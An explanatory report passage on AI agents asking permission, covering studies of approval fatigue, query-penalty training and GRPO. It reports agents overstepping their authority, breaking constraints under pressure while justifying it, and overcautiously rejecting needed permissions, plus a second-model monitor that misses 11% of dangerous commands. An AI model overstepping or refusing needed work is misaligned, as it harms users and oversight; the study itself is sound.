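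Agreement with the students is also poor evidence of judgement. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule based on risky words. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs of scenarios. The models responded in the expected direction in 46 to 71% of the pairs. Making an action irreversible lowered their rate of acting by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made little difference. These estimates are rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

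### Judging an action and taking it

Every model asked permission less often when it did the task itself than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked more often than any other model when judging, but less often than every model except GPT-OSS-20B when acting. A model's answers about a proposed action are therefore a poor predictor of how often it will ask its user for permission.

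The reason for the drop is unclear, because several things changed at once. In the acting version, the models had 15 simulated tools and could always ask a question, but they no longer saw a proposed action or a list of responses that mentioned permission. Without that reminder, they may not have considered asking. A switch to safer actions doesn't seem to explain most of the drop, because the models used the proposed tool in 60 to 84% of runs, and two reviewers who checked 200 of these calls estimated that about 95% carried out the intended action.

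The models did much better when a written policy settled whether to ask. Pochampally gave three of them such policies, and they were right at least 97% of the time. All six of their mistakes were unnecessary questions. They can evidently follow a rule about permission, so their difficulty is deciding what to do without one.

How an agent words its request also affects whether a "yes" leads to the action. Pochampally answered 227 of the models' questions with a fixed "yes". Of the 120 that only asked permission, 117 led to the action. The rest combined the request for permission with another question, such as when to act or which of two alternatives to choose, and a "yes" resolved these much less reliably. Only a third of the questions about timing led to the action.

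### Why Claude Code stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers ordinary use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 21% of stops were to get diagnostic information or test results, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 12% were because it lacked a password or other access. Only 11% were to get approval before acting. When people interrupted Claude, 32% did so to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

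Some of those corrections might have been unnecessary if the agent had asked first, but the data can't show how many, or how many of its questions were useful. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Complex tasks leave more details open and take more steps, so even an agent with no sense of which questions matter would be expected to ask more. Claude itself classified the reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions to check.

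Permission requests were probably a small share of the stops because Claude Code itself, rather than the model, already made most of them. At the time, its default settings required the user to approve each action, whether or not the model would have asked. Training can change only the model's own requests. Many users turned off the program's requests. New users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have switched from approving each action to watching Claude work.

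### Approval fatigue

People who approve one request after another may stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence of that, because a careful user in the folder example would say yes 98% of the time.

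The same announcement reports a more convincing experiment. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting a feature that replaces these prompts. But the drop during the sessions is what approval fatigue would produce.

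Asking is worth much less when the user is inattentive. The folder calculation assumes that the user always notices a deletion they would object to. If they noticed only 13.6% of the time, the request would be worth 0.136 × 2, or about 0.27, which is less than the penalty for asking. At 5% it would be worth 0.10. Besides interrupting the user, a needless request can make them less likely to catch a later mistake, and a fixed penalty per question doesn't account for this harm.

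Fewer prompts don't guarantee more attention, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked about every action. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked fewer of the excessive actions (Yan's figures imply about 40%, compared with about 60%).

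Most people had chosen "ask" for most of their rules and then said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, a person had approved 133. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the groups differed in more than the number of prompts. The people who approved every action also did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because excessive actions were common and the prompts described them in plain language.

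The information in a permission prompt also matters. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the prompt had given the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. Public reports mostly describe cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often this happens.

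A long record of approvals can also mislead a developer. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If an agent learns from such a record that its user rarely objects, it will underestimate the chance of an objection and won't ask permission often enough.

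### What the developers say

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants its models to ask about everything. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the October 2026 revision of its guidelines for model behaviour, which now rest on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. These values can conflict when a model is considering a risky action. Asking protects the user's control, but a user who delegated the job presumably didn't want to supervise every step.

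Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older example of an assistant that deletes every file when told to clean up a desktop has the same weakness, since almost anyone would say it should have asked first.

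Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. It opposes regulations that would make people approve every action, because it expects such rules to add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It thinks the priority should be letting people step in when they need to. But for high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions.

### Whether training against queries reduces caution

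The studies of query penalties discussed earlier don't report whether the trained models still asked permission before risky actions, and neither do the studies that trained models to ask fewer clarifying questions. The query-penalty studies mostly used mathematics problems and factual questions, where a skipped query leads to a wrong answer at worst. These studies therefore don't show whether such training makes models less cautious when caution is warranted.

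Training against needless questions could also teach a model not to ask permission before a risky action. If no simulated user in training objects to an action, a permission request can only lower the reward. Even if some users object, GRPO, a common training method, can still teach the model not to ask. Suppose a trainer uses it on the folder task with 50 simulated users, one of whom objects to the deletion. For each user, the model asks first in half of its attempts and deletes the folder at once in the other half.

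With the 49 users who agree, asking earns −1 and deleting earns 0. GRPO rescales these to advantages of −1 and +1. With the user who objects, asking earns −1 and deleting earns −100, which become +1 and −1. The loss of 100 now counts no more than a single interruption, so the average advantage of asking is

$$\frac{1 - 49}{50} = -0.96.$$

Training would discourage asking, even though asking has an average loss of 1 and deleting without asking has an average loss of 2. If the trainer subtracted the group's mean reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation, the average advantage of asking would be +0.5, and training would encourage it. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but it shows that training can discourage the better action even when the reward includes the right losses.

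On the other hand, a model may learn to skip needless calculator calls without becoming more willing to delete files without asking. Making fewer pointless requests might improve safety, because the user would read the remaining ones more carefully. Training can go too far, as with the model that learned to stop asking a second question even when its own reward favoured one, but the only risk in that case was picking the wrong item.

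In Pochampally's AuthorizationBench test, agents exceeded their authority in 10.5 to 26.6% of runs, and agents that asked the user first overstepped less often. But agents that ask may be more careful in general, so reducing their questions wouldn't necessarily make them overstep more.

Agents also break rules more often when conditions are difficult. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents travel-planning tasks that took more than 50 steps without feedback, or in which the tools sometimes failed. Both conditions made the agents less likely to respect their constraints, especially explicit ones such as the budget. Some of this may be ordinary error, since a longer task gives an agent more chances to lose track of a rule. Their main experiments created direct conflicts, such as forbidding flights when only a flight could meet the user's deadline.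 The right response was to refuse, but they report that agents tend to break the rule to complete the task, and that stronger reasoning makes this worse because models use it to justify the violation.

A tight limit on queries could put an agent in a similar position if it had to choose between checking and finishing the task. But these experiments changed the agents' circumstances, not their training, so they aren't evidence about how training with a query penalty affects a model.

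As in the medical cases, instructions to be careful can make a model too cautious. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents that operated a phone and responded to permission requests from its apps. In one example, a clock app asks for the microphone so that the user can stop alarms by voice. An agent that only has to set an alarm should deny the request or leave it to the user. Extra instructions reduced unnecessary approvals, but not consistently across models, and they sometimes made agents reject permissions that the task needed.

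### Ways to protect caution

A trainer could penalize only questions about facts and exempt permission requests. But the two are hard to tell apart, since nearly half of the questions that Pochampally answered with "yes" were not simple permission requests. A model could also avoid the penalty by phrasing every question as a request for approval, such as "Shall I book the morning flight?", and its user would soon stop reading the requests.

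Exempting only requests made before irreversible actions would limit this. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so asking before each one would mean about eight requests per thousand calls. But irreversibility is a crude guide to harm. Permanently deleting a temporary cache file hardly matters, while moving a meeting of 200 people could cause a lot of trouble even though it is easy to undo.

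The trainer can handle both cases by keeping the usual penalty for asking and also subtracting an amount proportional to the harm whenever the user objects to an action. If users object 2% of the time and the penalty for asking is 1, asking gives a higher expected reward only when the harm exceeds 50, whether or not the action is reversible. This is the best design in principle, but someone has to assign the harm a number, and the training method must preserve the size of that number, which GRPO's rescaling removes in the folder example.

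Developers can also leave the safety check to a separate system, so that training the agent to ask less doesn't weaken the check. Claude Code's auto mode, the default on most individual and team plans since August 2026, uses a second model to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. In Anthropic's experiment, the second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but points out that 11% of the commands would still have gone through.

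Making mistakes easier to undo reduces the need to ask. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent still needs permission to read sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. If the user in the folder example could restore the folder with a loss of 10, asking would be worth only 0.2, and the agent should delete the folder without asking.

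Whichever design a trainer chooses, they could check the result by running the model on matched pairs before and after training, with the model doing the tasks instead of judging proposed actions. After training, the model should ask less often before moving a thumbnail to the Trash, but no less often before permanently deleting a file the user might want back.
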